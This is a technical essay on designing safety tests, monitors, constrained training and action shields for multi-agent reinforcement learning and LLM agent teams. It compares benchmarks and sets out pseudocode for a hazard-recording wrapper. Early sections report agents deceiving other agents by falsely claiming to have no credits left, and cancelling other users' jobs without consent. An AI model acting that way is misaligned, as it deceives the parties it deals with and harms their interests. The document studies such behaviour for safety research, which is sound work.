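Realistic tests take a lot of compute. Running MAMUBench's 74 scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. The total would be 68 billion with the 20 runs per scenario that Paliskara and colleagues normally used. An episode of the delivery team involves 400 decisions. If a language model used 2,000 tokens for each decision, the episode would take 0.8 million tokens, less than a fiftieth of one run of a MAMUBench scenario. A designer with a small compute budget can therefore repeat a simple test many times and change one rule at a time.

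Results from realistic tasks are also harder to explain, because the surrounding software can cause failures that look like bad choices by the agents. In the personal assistant environment, an agent could place an order while it still had unread messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the special request. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 per cent of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5 per cent without the block. In the clinic, the software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of the 120 episodes where GPT-5.6-terra agents worked without direct messages.

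The most open-ended projects run without experimental control. In AI Village, agents with their own computers have worked together on the live internet for more than a year. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Adam Binksmith, co-founder of AI Digest, the non-profit that runs the project, compares it to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. Such a project can reveal harms that nobody had thought to test for, but their causes are hard to identify.

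Agents may also fail before they reach the hazard. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya and Wang, 2025) tested five models on 356 tasks with real tools such as web browsers and file systems. In 40 to 49 per cent of tasks, the agent got stuck before it had a chance to do harm. Today's models would probably get further, but a designer would still have to distinguish safe agents from those that never reached the hazard.

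Labelling the harm may be the hardest part. In the OpenAgentSafety tasks where agents reached the hazard, a judge model found unsafe behaviour in 51 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model tested, while coded rules found it in about 33 per cent. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the judge also counted failed attempts, but judges also make mistakes. Akkil and colleagues checked 28 cases of deception that a judge model had flagged in Emergence World's mixed town against the simulation's records. They confirmed only 12, while seven were false alarms and nine could not be checked. Paliskara and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether an agent had consented to losing a job, and did not compare its verdicts with human ones.

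Some realistic harms can be detected without a judge, though. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, mainly agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none left. The simulation's ledger showed their true balances. In the compute environment, the log shows who cancelled each job, so only consent requires interpretation. If agents had to record their consent through a tool, code could detect every unauthorised cancellation exactly. A realistic task with records like these would keep much of the precision of a simple hazard.

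### Do simple hazards predict realistic behaviour?

An experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would run the same agents on a simple hazard and a realistic one, rank them on each by how much harm they caused, and report how well the two rankings agree. A standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five agents come out in the same order on both tests, except that second and third place are swapped. Then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders agree at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a result about 4 per cent of the time. With two separate swaps, ρ falls to 0.8 and the figure rises to nearly 7 per cent. Five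 models are therefore barely enough, and a convincing study would need more.

The comparison would be most informative if each simple hazard had a realistic partner with a similar structure. The environments in *Worse Together* suggest some pairs:

| Simple hazard | Realistic partner |
|---|---|
| Entering an unsafe zone | Cancelling another user's job without permission |
| Colliding with another agent | Overriding another user's changes to a shared order |
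| Blocking an agent with an urgent load | Holding up an important fix in a merge queue |
| Emptying the charging store | Spending the token budget on jobs that never finish |

More capable models may do better on both tests simply because they make fewer mistakes, so the study should compare agents that complete similar amounts of the task. It should also run each test twice, because noise limits how high the correlation between the two tests can be. If scores on each test correlate at only 0.7 with scores on a repeat of the same test, then even two tests of the same trait would correlate at about 0.7 with each other.

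Neither Paliskara and colleagues nor Srinivasan and colleagues included a simple hazard in their comparisons, but their results show that realistic tests can rank the same models differently. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news recommender, where its gap was 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. In *Worse Together*, Sonnet 5 was second only to Opus 5 at leaving other users' jobs alone. However, its teams tied with GPT-5.6-terra's for last place in the harder clinic scenarios, where each patient's details arrived over several calls, although the clinic score measures success more than restraint.

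A simple hazard should therefore be judged against how well one realistic task predicts behaviour on another, because expecting perfect prediction would be unfair. If the delivery team's zone or charging store predicted behaviour on the sepsis task about as well as the news recommender does, it would be better to start with the simple test, which costs far less and has exact labels. If the simple test did much worse, it would be useful only as a minimal safety check.

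## Recording hazards without changing the environment's interface

Whichever hazard a designer chooses, some code has to detect and count it. Researchers often have agents and training programs that already work with the environment, and adding this code to the simulation itself may break them or change the agents' behaviour for reasons unrelated to safety. A designer can avoid this by using a wrapper, which is code placed around an environment that passes its calls through and may read or alter them. A monitor is a wrapper that records hazards without altering the calls.

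### What reset and step return

Most reinforcement learning code controls its environment through two calls, reset and step. Gymnasium, an open-source library for single agents, sets the usual form for both. As the Farama Foundation's *Env* documents, reset takes an optional seed for the random number generator and returns the first observation, along with a dictionary named info. Step takes one action and returns five values:

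- observation, which is what the agent sees next;
- reward;
- terminated, which is true if the task itself has ended, for example because the agent reached its goal;
- truncated, which is true if something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the episode short;
- info, which holds diagnostic data such as performance metrics or variables hidden from the agent.

PettingZoo is the same organisation's library for several agents. In its parallel form, which the Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* sets out, all agents act at once. Step takes a dictionary with one action per agent and returns five dictionaries, in the same order as Gymnasium's five values, each with one entry per agent. On a tick when agent 2 makes a delivery, the delivery team's actions and rewards might be:

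```
actions = {agent_1: right, agent_2: right, agent_3: wait, agent_4: up}
rewards = {agent_1: 0,     agent_2: 10,    agent_3: 0,    agent_4: 0}
```

The environment also keeps a list of the names of active agents, which can change during an episode, and a fixed list of the names of all agents that could appear. Another call, state, returns a view of the whole simulation for training methods that use more information than any one agent has.

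### What has to stay the same

Adding a monitor must not change the agents' observations, rewards or available actions, or when and why episodes end. The only visible difference should be an extra entry in `info`, which exists for this kind of data.

The monitor must also leave the simulation's random draws unchanged, and this is the easiest requirement to break by accident. Suppose the simulator picks each parcel's destination at random. If the monitor uses the same random number generator to choose which ticks to log in detail, it uses up numbers the simulator would have used, and later parcels go to different doors. A monitor that needs random numbers should have its own generator.

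A monitor can record only what the environment already allows to happen. The zone and collision labels work on the delivery team's base version, because agents can already enter the marked cells and pass through one another. A charging store that can run out, or a wall with a gap for one agent at a time, changes the simulation itself, so the designer has to build it first. The designer also has to change the environment first to show agents the marked cells or the stock, if their observations leave these out. The modified environment becomes the new reference version, which the monitor must not change.

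### Three places for the cost

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated robot environments. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that safety requirements should be separate from task performance, and they gave each environment a reward function and separate cost functions. The `step` method returned the four values that were standard at the time, with the costs in the `info` dictionary.

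Existing training code could therefore run on Safety Gym unchanged, but code that read the costs had to handle missing entries. Safety Gym added an entry for a type of cost only when the event happened, whereas the training library ALF needed the same entries at every step. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020) solves this with a wrapper that fills in zeros. A monitor should avoid the problem by writing every entry on every tick, including zeros.

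The larger risk with `info` is that users may not read it. Until version 0.26 of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, `step` returned a single flag, `done`, to mark the end of an episode, and `info` recorded whether a time limit had caused it. Many learning algorithms need this information because they estimate future reward, which is zero after a true ending but not after a cut-off. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many implementations missed the entry. Of the top four tutorials in a July 2022 search for "DQN tutorial", only one handled it correctly. Gym's developers split `done` into two return values and rejected backward-compatible alternatives because old code would have kept ignoring the difference.

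Safety-Gymnasium also makes the cost hard to miss, because its step returns six values, with the cost third, after the reward. *Basic Usage* tells Gymnasium users to expect "near zero migration cost", which is fair for new code but optimistic for existing code. A program that expects five values stops with an error at the first step. Worse, a program that picks out values by position could treat the first harm as the end of the episode, because the third value used to show that the task had ended.

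Ordinary Gymnasium wrappers also require five return values, so Ji and colleagues supply two converters. One moves the cost into `info` so that ordinary wrappers can be applied, and the other moves it back out. Ji and colleagues also offer a second version of every environment, with five return values and the cost in `info`. The interface in *Wrapping (multi-agents)*, from the training library skrl, has exactly five return values, so a sixth would need a converter there too.

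*MASA-Safe-RL* (Goodall, Adalat and colleagues, 2025) computes the cost outside the environment's code. One function turns each observation into a set of labels, such as "collision", and a wrapper stores them in `info`, so `step` still returns five values. A second function turns the labels into a cost, and a third adds up the costs and checks the total against a budget. The multi-agent version, documented in MASA-Safe-RL's *Constrained Markov Game (CMG)*, allows a separate budget for any subset of agents, and the subsets can overlap. The delivery team could have one budget for each agent, one for the two agents that share a detour, and one for the whole team.

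| Design | Values from step | Who defines the hazard | Training code that ignores costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 4 (5 in current Gymnasium) | The environment | Runs |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 6 | The environment | Stops, or misreads the cost |
| MASA-Safe-RL | 5 | A separate function | Runs |

The third design suits a first testbed best. The designer can revise or test the definition of a hazard without changing the simulation, and reward-only agents, which every testbed needs for comparison, can train with their existing code. The danger is that a constrained learner may never find the cost and train as though every step were safe. PowerZooJax, a suite of simulated power systems, has a wrapper that looks for the cost under three names in turn, which shows how easily naming becomes inconsistent. Training code for constrained learners should look for one agreed name and stop with an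 error if it is missing.

### From labels to costs

In MASA-Safe-RL, the cost at each step depends only on the labels that are true at that step. This is a useful rule for a testbed because it lets the designer change the costs later. If the log holds every agent's labels for every tick, anyone can work out what the totals would have been with collisions costing twice as much, without running the agents again. (The agents might have behaved differently if they had trained on the new costs, of course.)

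The rule also means that a distinction missing from the labels cannot affect the cost. If three agents drive into one cell, they form three colliding pairs, but each agent gets only the label "collision". A designer who wants to assign a cost only to the agent that drove into a stopped one needs a second label for that case.

Small costs can also be missed. Under the convention in MASA-Safe-RL's *Cost Function*, components that deal with the probability of harm treat a cost as a violation only if it is above 0.5. If two agents split the blame for a crash and each has a cost of 0.5, those components would record no violation, although a budget would still count the crash in full.

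These four labels cover the delivery team's candidate hazards:

| Label | True after a tick if | What the code needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | The agent is in an unsafe cell | That agent's position |
| Collision | The agent and another began the tick in different cells, then entered the same cell or swapped | All positions, before and after |
| Blocking | The agent, carrying nothing, has stayed in the gap for more than three ticks in a row while a loaded agent waited to its left | All positions and loads, and a count of ticks |
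| Low stock | A new charging round has begun with fewer than 90 units in the store | The stock, and the round number before and after |

Only the zone label depends on a single agent at a single moment. The collision label depends on every agent's position, and the blocking label requires a count that carries over from tick to tick. The low-stock label applies to the whole team. The code has to save the last round number so that it doesn't count the same shortage on every tick of the round. To work out who caused the shortage, it also has to save the stock at the start of the round and how much each agent has drawn since.

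MASA-Safe-RL's *Labelling Function* advises keeping memory out of the labelling code and leaving it to the part that tracks budgets. That works well for adding up costs. But a swap of cells can't be detected from the current positions alone, so the delivery team's monitor needs memory before it can compute the labels.

### A monitor for the delivery team

The pseudocode below computes all four labels. "Old" and "new" are the simulation's states before and after the tick. An agent's "stay" is the number of consecutive ticks it has held up a loaded agent.

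```
PRICE: zone 1, collision 0.5, blocking 1, low_stock 1

reset(seed, options):
    obs, infos = env.reset(seed, options)
    old = read_state()
    for every possible agent i:  stay[i] = 0, total[i] = 0
    team_total = 0
    add empty labels and zero costs to a copy of infos
    return obs, infos

step(actions):
    obs, rewards, terminated, truncated, infos = env.step(actions)
    new = read_state()

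    for every agent i in actions:
        labels[i] = empty set
        if new.cell[i] is in ZONE:
            add "zone"
        if, for any other agent j in actions, old.cell[i] != old.cell[j]
           and (new.cell[i] == new.cell[j]
                or (new.cell[i] == old.cell[j]
                    and new.cell[j] == old.cell[i])):
            add "collision"
        if i was in GAP, empty, in both old and new,
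           with a loaded agent to its left both times:
            stay[i] = stay[i] + 1
        else:
            stay[i] = 0
        if stay[i] > 3:
            add "blocking"
        cost[i] = sum of PRICE over labels[i]
        total[i] = total[i] + cost[i]

    team_labels = empty set
    if new.round > old.round and new.stock < 90:
        add "low_stock" to team_labels
    team_cost = sum of all cost[i] + PRICE of team_labels
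    team_total = team_total + team_cost

    add labels, costs and totals to a copy of infos
    old = new
    return obs, rewards, terminated, truncated, infos
```

The monitor copies `infos` before adding to it, so it cannot overwrite a dictionary that the simulation still uses. MASA-Safe-RL's labelling wrapper also copies `infos` first.

PettingZoo's `infos` dictionary has an entry for each agent but none for the team. Adding an invented agent named "team" could crash training code that loops over the names. Putting the team's figures in every agent's entry is safer, but a logging program that sums the entries will count each shortage once per agent.

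The earlier head-on swap also shows why the monitor needs the joint state. This time the row runs through the zone in columns 4 and 5, with agent 1 driving right and agent 2 driving left.

| Tick | Agent 1's column | Agent 2's column | Labels for each agent | Cost for each | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Zone | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | Zone, collision | 1.5 | 5 |
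| 5 | 6 | 3 | None | 0 | 5 |

A wrapper around agent 1 alone would record it passing through columns 3, 4, 5 and 6, with two ticks in the zone and no crash. Adding a separate wrapper around agent 2 wouldn't help, because neither wrapper has the other agent's position. Code that read both agents' positions but didn't store earlier ones would also miss the swap. In either case the team total would be 4 instead of 5.

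### When the state is hidden

The pseudocode relies on a function that reads the simulation's state, which not every environment provides. PettingZoo defines a `state` method, but the default version in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.utils.env* raises an error unless the environment's developer implements it.

One substitute is to combine all the agents' observations. A wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for momaland.utils.parallel_wrappers* does this for a different purpose. It gives a single central agent the global state if there is one, and the agents' combined observations otherwise. Combined observations can still miss part of the state. If the delivery agents see only the cells around them, and none is near the charging store, their combined observations don't include the stock.

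By convention, MASA-Safe-RL computes labels from observations, never from the environment's internal state. Goodall and colleagues give compatibility with environments where agents see only part of the scene as one reason. The rule is sensible when an agent, or a safety layer acting for it, has to use the labels during the task, since a real robot would have no access to hidden facts. It is too strict for measurement, because it misses harm that no agent observes. MASA-Safe-RL's two-player crash game avoids this problem because each observation includes both players' last moves.

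For the delivery team, the best solution is to add one function to the environment that returns a copy of the positions, loads, stock and round number. Existing programs never call this function, so nothing changes for them. A monitor can also read the simulator's internal variables directly, which requires no new function, but the monitor may stop working or read the wrong variable when somebody updates the simulator.

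### Agents that leave and agents that take turns

If agent 3's shift ends after round three, PettingZoo removes it from the list of active agents. The monitor should stop checking its position but keep its totals. Otherwise, an agent could empty the charging store on its last turn, and the record of its costs would be lost when it left. The pseudocode therefore keeps totals for every possible agent and computes labels for every agent that acted during the tick, including any that left at the end of it.

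Some training software keeps returning observations for agents that have departed. PufferLib, for example, keeps a fixed number of agent slots and fills an inactive agent's observation with zeros. A monitor that read positions from those observations might record two departed agents as both standing in cell (0, 0). To avoid this error, the monitor would have to check PufferLib's list of active agents.

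In PettingZoo's turn-based environments, each call to step moves one agent. If the monitor ran after every call, it would record a cost of 4 for an agent that spent one tick in the zone, because it would count that agent after each of the four agents' moves. It would also record false collisions that come from moving agents one at a time. The monitor should therefore compare positions only after all the agents have moved. Similarly, PettingZoo's converter can turn a turn-based environment into a parallel one only if the environment updates once, at the end of each round of turns.

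If agents need to learn from costs in the turn-based form, each agent's costs must accumulate between its turns. PettingZoo already does this for rewards, so an agent receives everything it has earned since it last acted. If costs don't accumulate too, an agent hit by another between turns might never receive the cost of the crash.

### Wrapper order

Researchers often put several wrappers around one environment, each enclosing the last. MASA-Safe-RL's *Basic Usage* specifies that the time limit goes on first, followed by labels, the constraint, and then the wrappers that report results. The example code puts the time limit closest to the environment, although the reference text further down the page calls it the outermost wrapper. The example's order makes more sense. If the time limit were outside the monitor, the monitor would not receive the end-of-episode signal it needs to write its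 final totals.

Wrappers that change observations should go outside the monitor. Training code often rescales observations, so column 4 of 8 might become 0.5, and the monitor could not read the column number directly from the rescaled version. Wrappers that start a new episode automatically should also go outside. Otherwise, the last tick of one episode would be followed directly by the first tick of the next, and agents would appear to jump from their doors back to the depot. Layers that alter actions, such as shields, should go outside too, so that the monitor records what actually happened.

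The monitor's entry in info needs a name that no other wrapper uses. For example, the Farama Foundation's *Misc Wrappers* describes how Gymnasium's standard statistics wrapper writes its results under the name "episode". If the monitor used the same name, it could overwrite the reward totals or lose its own entry.

### The identical-trajectory test

A designer can check that the monitor changes nothing by running the environment with and without it. Given the same seed and the same actions, both versions should produce the same episode, tick for tick. The test has four steps:

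1. Run two bare copies of the environment with the same seed and confirm that they match. The seed test in the Farama Foundation's *Testing Environments* does this. If the bare copies differ, a later mismatch won't show that the monitor is at fault.
2. Write down a fixed list of joint actions. If each copy sampled its own random actions, differences in sampling could look like differences between the environments.
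3. Reset a bare copy and a monitored copy with the same seed and run both through the list. At every tick, compare the observations, the rewards, both ending flags, the active agents, and everything in info except the monitor's own entry.
4. Reset both copies without a seed and repeat for several more episodes.

The last step matters because Gymnasium users normally set the seed once, and later resets keep using the same random number generator. A monitor that drew one number from that generator at the end of each episode would pass in the first episode and fail in the second. The Farama Foundation also notes that some environments stop being reproducible only long after they start.

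The point where the two versions first differ often identifies the mistake:

| Mistake in the monitor | First difference |
|---|---|
| Doesn't pass the seed on to reset | The first random choice of the episode |
| Uses the simulation's random number generator | The next random choice, such as a parcel's destination |
| Alters the state while reading it | The next observation |
| Swaps the two ending flags | The last tick of the episode |

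In a grid environment, the versions with and without the monitor should match exactly. In some physics simulators, data left over from earlier runs causes barely detectable differences when the same copy restarts from the same seed, and PettingZoo lets users skip that part of its seed test. A designer using such a simulator could allow a small tolerance, but should set it by comparing two copies before adding the monitor.

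The action list should trigger every label at least once. With random movement, an empty agent might never wait in the gap for four ticks beside a loaded one, so the code for blocking would run without ever adding a label. Scripted actions also make it possible to check that the labels are correct. Identical trajectories show only that the monitor doesn't affect the agents' movement, which would be true even if it labelled every tick as safe.

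To check the labels, the designer needs episodes whose correct results are known in advance. The tutorial in MASA-Safe-RL's *Labels, Costs, and Infos* includes one in which four downward moves from a particular seed bring the agent to a forbidden blue cell, for an expected total cost of 1. For the delivery team, the designer can script the head-on drive through the zone, which should give a team total of 5 after five ticks.

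A final check is to train a reward-only agent with and without the monitor, using the same seeds. If repeated runs without the monitor give identical results but adding the monitor changes them, some part of the training program must be using `info`.

### Showing agents their cost or budget

A monitor writes costs to `info`, which agents normally don't see. But if the agents are language models and the code that turns each observation into a prompt prints all of `info`, they will read their own costs.

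Showing agents their costs changes their observations and so changes the experiment. As with Gallego's warnings, a difference between agents that see their costs and agents that don't could come from the extra information alone. A neural network trained on the original observations may also be unable to accept an extra number.

If the limit must hold in every episode, there is good reason to show agents the remaining budget. Suppose the team has a budget of 3 and an agent could save time by crossing two unsafe cells, which would use 2 of it. The agent may cross only if the team has used no more than 1 so far, and the agents' positions don't reveal that. The Farama Foundation similarly argues that agents need to know how much time is left if a deadline is part of the task, and Gymnasium has a wrapper that adds the remaining time to the observation. When the limit applies only to the average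 over many episodes, agents can meet it without knowing the running total.

The code that displays the budget should be a separate wrapper outside the monitor, so that the designer can turn it on or off without changing the measurements. With the display on, the identical-trajectory test will fail on observations, as it should, and the designer can report results for both versions.

Agents can also learn about each other from a visible team budget. If it falls by 1 while agent 1 is on a clear row, agent 1 can infer that another agent caused harm. The budget is also a shared stock, so an agent that sees it shrinking has a reason to use what remains before the others do.

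## Making agents heed hazards: penalties, constrained training and shields

A monitor doesn't stop agents from causing harm when harm earns them more reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for reducing such harm into three groups. Some change the reward, some add a separate cost and train agents to limit it, and some block unsafe actions as agents attempt them.

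### A penalty is a price

A penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from an agent's reward each time a label is true. It lets the agent trade harm against reward, but doesn't set a limit on acceptable harm. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step. Its shortest route takes 6 steps and crosses two zone cells, while the detour takes 10 steps. With a penalty of p points per zone cell, the short route loses 6 + 2p points and the detour loses 10, so the agent crosses the zone whenever p is below 2. If a change to the map lengthens the detour to 14 steps, the threshold rises to 4, and a penalty of 3 no longer keeps the agent out.

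The right penalty is easy to miscalculate. In the delivery team, an agent that ignores the zone spends 28 ticks in it and earns 10 points more than one that always takes the detour. Dividing 10 by 28 suggests that a penalty of 0.36 points per tick would keep it out. But the agent has nine ticks to spare and each detour adds two, so it can take the detour for four of its 13 crossings and still deliver seven parcels. It then spends only 18 ticks in the zone, so the penalty must exceed 10/18, or about 0.56, to keep it out. A lower penalty only cuts its time in the zone to 18 ticks, and no penalty level makes 10 ticks the best choice.

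Agents that learn by trial and error may also respond badly to a penalty that seems high enough in theory. The agents that gave up on their targets in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* used independent Q-learning, where each agent learns the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent. Higher penalties also made journeys longer. With CQ-learning, which takes the other agent into account where conflicts arise, a modest penalty was enough to remove most collisions, but the final evaluation still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions on each of the four grid maps.

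In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025), grid agents lost a little reward at every step, and a collision ended the episode. Early in training, the agents learned to crash into each other immediately, because one large loss was better than hundreds of small ones. If each step loses 1 point and an episode can last 500 steps, a quick crash is better than wandering until the end unless the collision penalty is close to 500 points. In the delivery team, a collision doesn't end the episode, so agents can't escape later losses by crashing. The opposite problem appeared in a simulated kitchen based on the game Overcooked, where a large collision penalty left agents "afraid" to move at all.

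### Training against a budget

Constrained training starts from the budget and lets the algorithm look for the price. The usual method combines reward, cost and budget in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

As before, J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training adjusts the agents' policies to raise L, and after each round it also adjusts the price:

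λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η · (J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. The penalty weight rises if the team exceeded its budget and falls if it stayed below. It can't fall below zero, because a negative weight would reward the agents for causing harm.

Suppose the delivery team's budget is 3, η is 0.001, λ starts at 0, and the agents adapt fully to each new λ. At first they ignore the zone, for a team cost of 112, so λ rises by 0.109. The agents then do better by using their spare ticks for detours, which lowers the cost to 72, and λ rises by 0.069 per round. Seven rounds later it reaches 0.592, above the threshold of 0.56, and all four agents stay out. With the cost at zero, λ falls by 0.003 per round until it drops below the threshold, and the agents go back in for one round. From then on, they enter the zone in one round out of 24, for an average cost of 72/24 = 3.

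Training has met the budget on average, but none of the policies it produced has a cost near 3. Real learners adapt more gradually, which should reduce these swings. A designer who tests only the last saved version of the agents could still get a reckless or overcautious team by chance, so it is better to test several versions from late in training.

With a budget of zero, λ can only rise or stay where it is, because cost is never negative. Every accident during exploration therefore raises the penalty permanently, which creates the same risk as a growing penalty, that agents stop trying. Adalat and colleagues used a budget of zero for the constrained methods in their comparison, with λ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.05. If a designer will accept no harm at all, a shield is usually a better choice.

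*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first widely used constrained algorithms for several agents, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty multiplier to MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm. In MACPO, agents update one after another, and each looks for a policy close to its present one that improves the team's reward while keeping its own predicted cost within its limits.

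Gu and colleagues proved that with small enough updates of this kind, the team's reward never falls and every limit holds throughout training. The proof applies to an idealised procedure that compares old and new policies in every state, which is often impossible in practice. In their experiments with simulated robots, both algorithms met the limits and earned rewards comparable to other methods. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that MAPPO-Lagrangian needs less computing time on most difficult tasks and is easy to implement, but does not guarantee that hard limits are met.

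Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, object that both methods limit cost only on average, although a single violation can be catastrophic. They also point out that harm is unavoidable from some states, so it makes no sense to train agents to earn reward while staying safe from there. In their method, every agent learns two policies. The safety policy ignores reward and learns which states allow the team to stay safe indefinitely. The task policy earns reward, but in those states it may choose only actions that leave the safety policies able to keep the team safe.

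Agents in this method also update one at a time, which keeps the calculation manageable. For the delivery team, one round of updates compares 4 × 5 = 20 actions in each state, while a search over joint actions would compare 625. However, training may stop at a result that no agent can safely improve alone, even though two agents could by changing together. Li and Azizan report much higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

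More recent work deals with the harm that a whole team causes. As the payload example showed, a method that blames all the robots equally can leave them deadlocked. Zheng and colleagues therefore use two versions of the cost. The multiplier depends on the team's total, but each agent learns from its own share:

c_i = N · Δc · z_i / (z_1 + … + z_N)

N is the number of agents, Δc is the increase in the team's cost at that step, and z_i measures how strongly agent i's action affected the violation. If three robots have z values of 6, 3 and 1 and the cost rises by 2, their shares are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which average 2. Compared with other constrained methods, this method raised the rate of safe successes in a navigation task by 11.1 per cent and moved 50 to 68 per cent more traffic through a simulated road network.

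Two details limit its use in a testbed. The influence z_i has a size but no direction, so a robot that pulled the payload away from an obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushed it in. The team's cost also records only the worst violation so far. That suits a payload that must never hit anything hard, but it would not count the ticks agents spend in an unsafe zone.

### From a safety rule to a replaced action

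A shield checks the agents' actions before the simulation carries them out. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explain how to build one with a corridor of six cells. A blue agent stands in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay, and earns 10 points for reaching either end. The construction has four steps:

1. Write the rule. The agents must never share a cell. When blue is directly to the left of orange, three joint actions are also forbidden, written here with blue's move first: (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay). The mirror images apply when blue is on the right.
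2. Model the danger. The shield needs to know only how each joint action changes the distance between the agents, so its model can leave out the rewards and the rest of the map.
3. Work out which situations are safe. A program treats the agents and the environment as opponents in a game, and finds every situation from which the agents can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
4. Check each joint action. The shield passes on a safe one unchanged. It replaces an unsafe one with a safe one that changes as few agents' moves as possible, and deducts a fixed punishment from any agent whose move it changed.

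Suppose blue stays and orange moves left. The shield replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay), and orange loses 1 point. The agents remain in cells 3 and 4 and do not collide.

The choice of replacement also determines which agent is blamed. If two agents drive at each other, stopping one is not enough, since the other would run into it. The smallest safe change is to turn one agent round, and the shield's tie-breaking rule determines which. Here the shield could equally well have changed blue's move to give (left, left), which sends both agents along the corridor in the same direction, but then blue would have lost the point. A designer should therefore report the tie-breaking rule with the results, just as with the order in which a simulator moves its agents.

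ElSayed-Aly and colleagues then tested shields on their four grid maps. CQ-learning with a single central shield had no collisions on any map and earned more reward than CQ-learning alone on three. On the MIT map, it averaged 74 points, compared with 30 without the shield. But the researchers could not build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

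Their alternative divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield. An agent can cross a border only when the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise waits. This version also prevented every collision, though the waiting can lower rewards. On the MIT map, the average fell to 38 points.

Smaller shields also made it possible to protect four agents in two navigation tasks. The agents learned with MADDPG, an algorithm that trains each agent with a model of how the others behave. Without shields, they averaged about 207 collisions over 20,000 training episodes in one task and 14,419 in the other. With shields, they had none in either task. But in the task with more collisions, the unshielded team earned more reward, probably because the penalty of 1 point per collision was too small to make avoiding collisions worthwhile.

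### Looking ahead

The shield needs the game in the third step because an action can be harmless now and still make harm unavoidable later. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge. Könighofer and colleagues describe how a program finds such situations by working backwards. It starts with the states that break the rule, adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into one of them, and repeats this until there are none left to add. Agents in the delivery grid have no momentum, so checking one tick ahead is enough for zones and collisions. If every agent is outside the zone and in its own cell, they can always stay safe by waiting.

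A shield that guards against the worst case can rule out too much. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone delivered packages in wind that blew it off course 5 per cent of the time. A shield that forbade all risk sent it the long way round a building. Shields that accepted a risk of 3 or 5 per cent over the next 20 steps let it fly between buildings. Drones trained with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than those trained with no shield or with the strictest one, but they sometimes crashed.

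The total risk can exceed such a limit even with the shield in place. The shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the total risk within the limit by behaving as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing makes the agent do so. Suppose one action carries a 10 per cent chance of harm, another carries none, and the limit is 10 per cent over four steps. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always switch to the safe one. An agent that never switches comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent.

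All these guarantees also depend on the shield's model being correct. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), admit that they wrote several models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they got one right. It therefore makes sense to keep the monitor running underneath a shield, with its hazard code written separately from the shield's. If the monitor records a hazard that the shield should have blocked, at least one of the two has a mistake.

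### When safety depends on both agents

A central shield has to receive every agent's intended move before any of them acts. If agents can't communicate, each needs its own shield, which makes joint constraints hard to enforce. Adalat and colleagues show why with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. In the delivery team, 1 could mean entering the gap in the wall and 0 waiting.

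| | Agent 2 waits (0) | Agent 2 enters (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits (0) | Safe | Safe |
| Agent 1 enters (1) | Safe, highest team reward | Unsafe |

A central shield allows three of the four pairs. An independent shield that must be safe whatever the other agent does can never let its agent enter the gap, because the other might enter too. Two such shields therefore allow only (0, 0). This prevents collisions, but neither agent gets through, and the team can't choose (1, 0), the best safe pair.

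The 2022 method of Melcer and colleagues avoids this by splitting up a central shield in advance. It starts from one safe pair and tries to add one action at a time, keeping the action only if every new combination is safe. Suppose it starts from (0, 0). Adding 1 for agent 1 creates (1, 0), which is safe, so the action stays. Adding 1 for agent 2 would then create (0, 1) and the unsafe pair (1, 1), so the method rejects it. Agent 1 now has the right of way and agent 2 must wait. The order in which actions are considered is arbitrary and does not depend on reward. If the method had considered agent 2 first, the roles would be reversed and the team would lose its best pair.

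Independent shields allowed only slightly fewer actions on average than a central shield. For two agents with five actions each, the central shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the independent shields together allowed 22.07. Most of the restrictions apply where agents compete for the same cells. The averages understate those restrictions because they also include agents that are far apart and can do anything. None of the shielded agents committed a violation. Melcer and colleagues found no consistent difference in reward between the two kinds of shield, although agents with independent shields earned less on three of the four maps when they started in random places.

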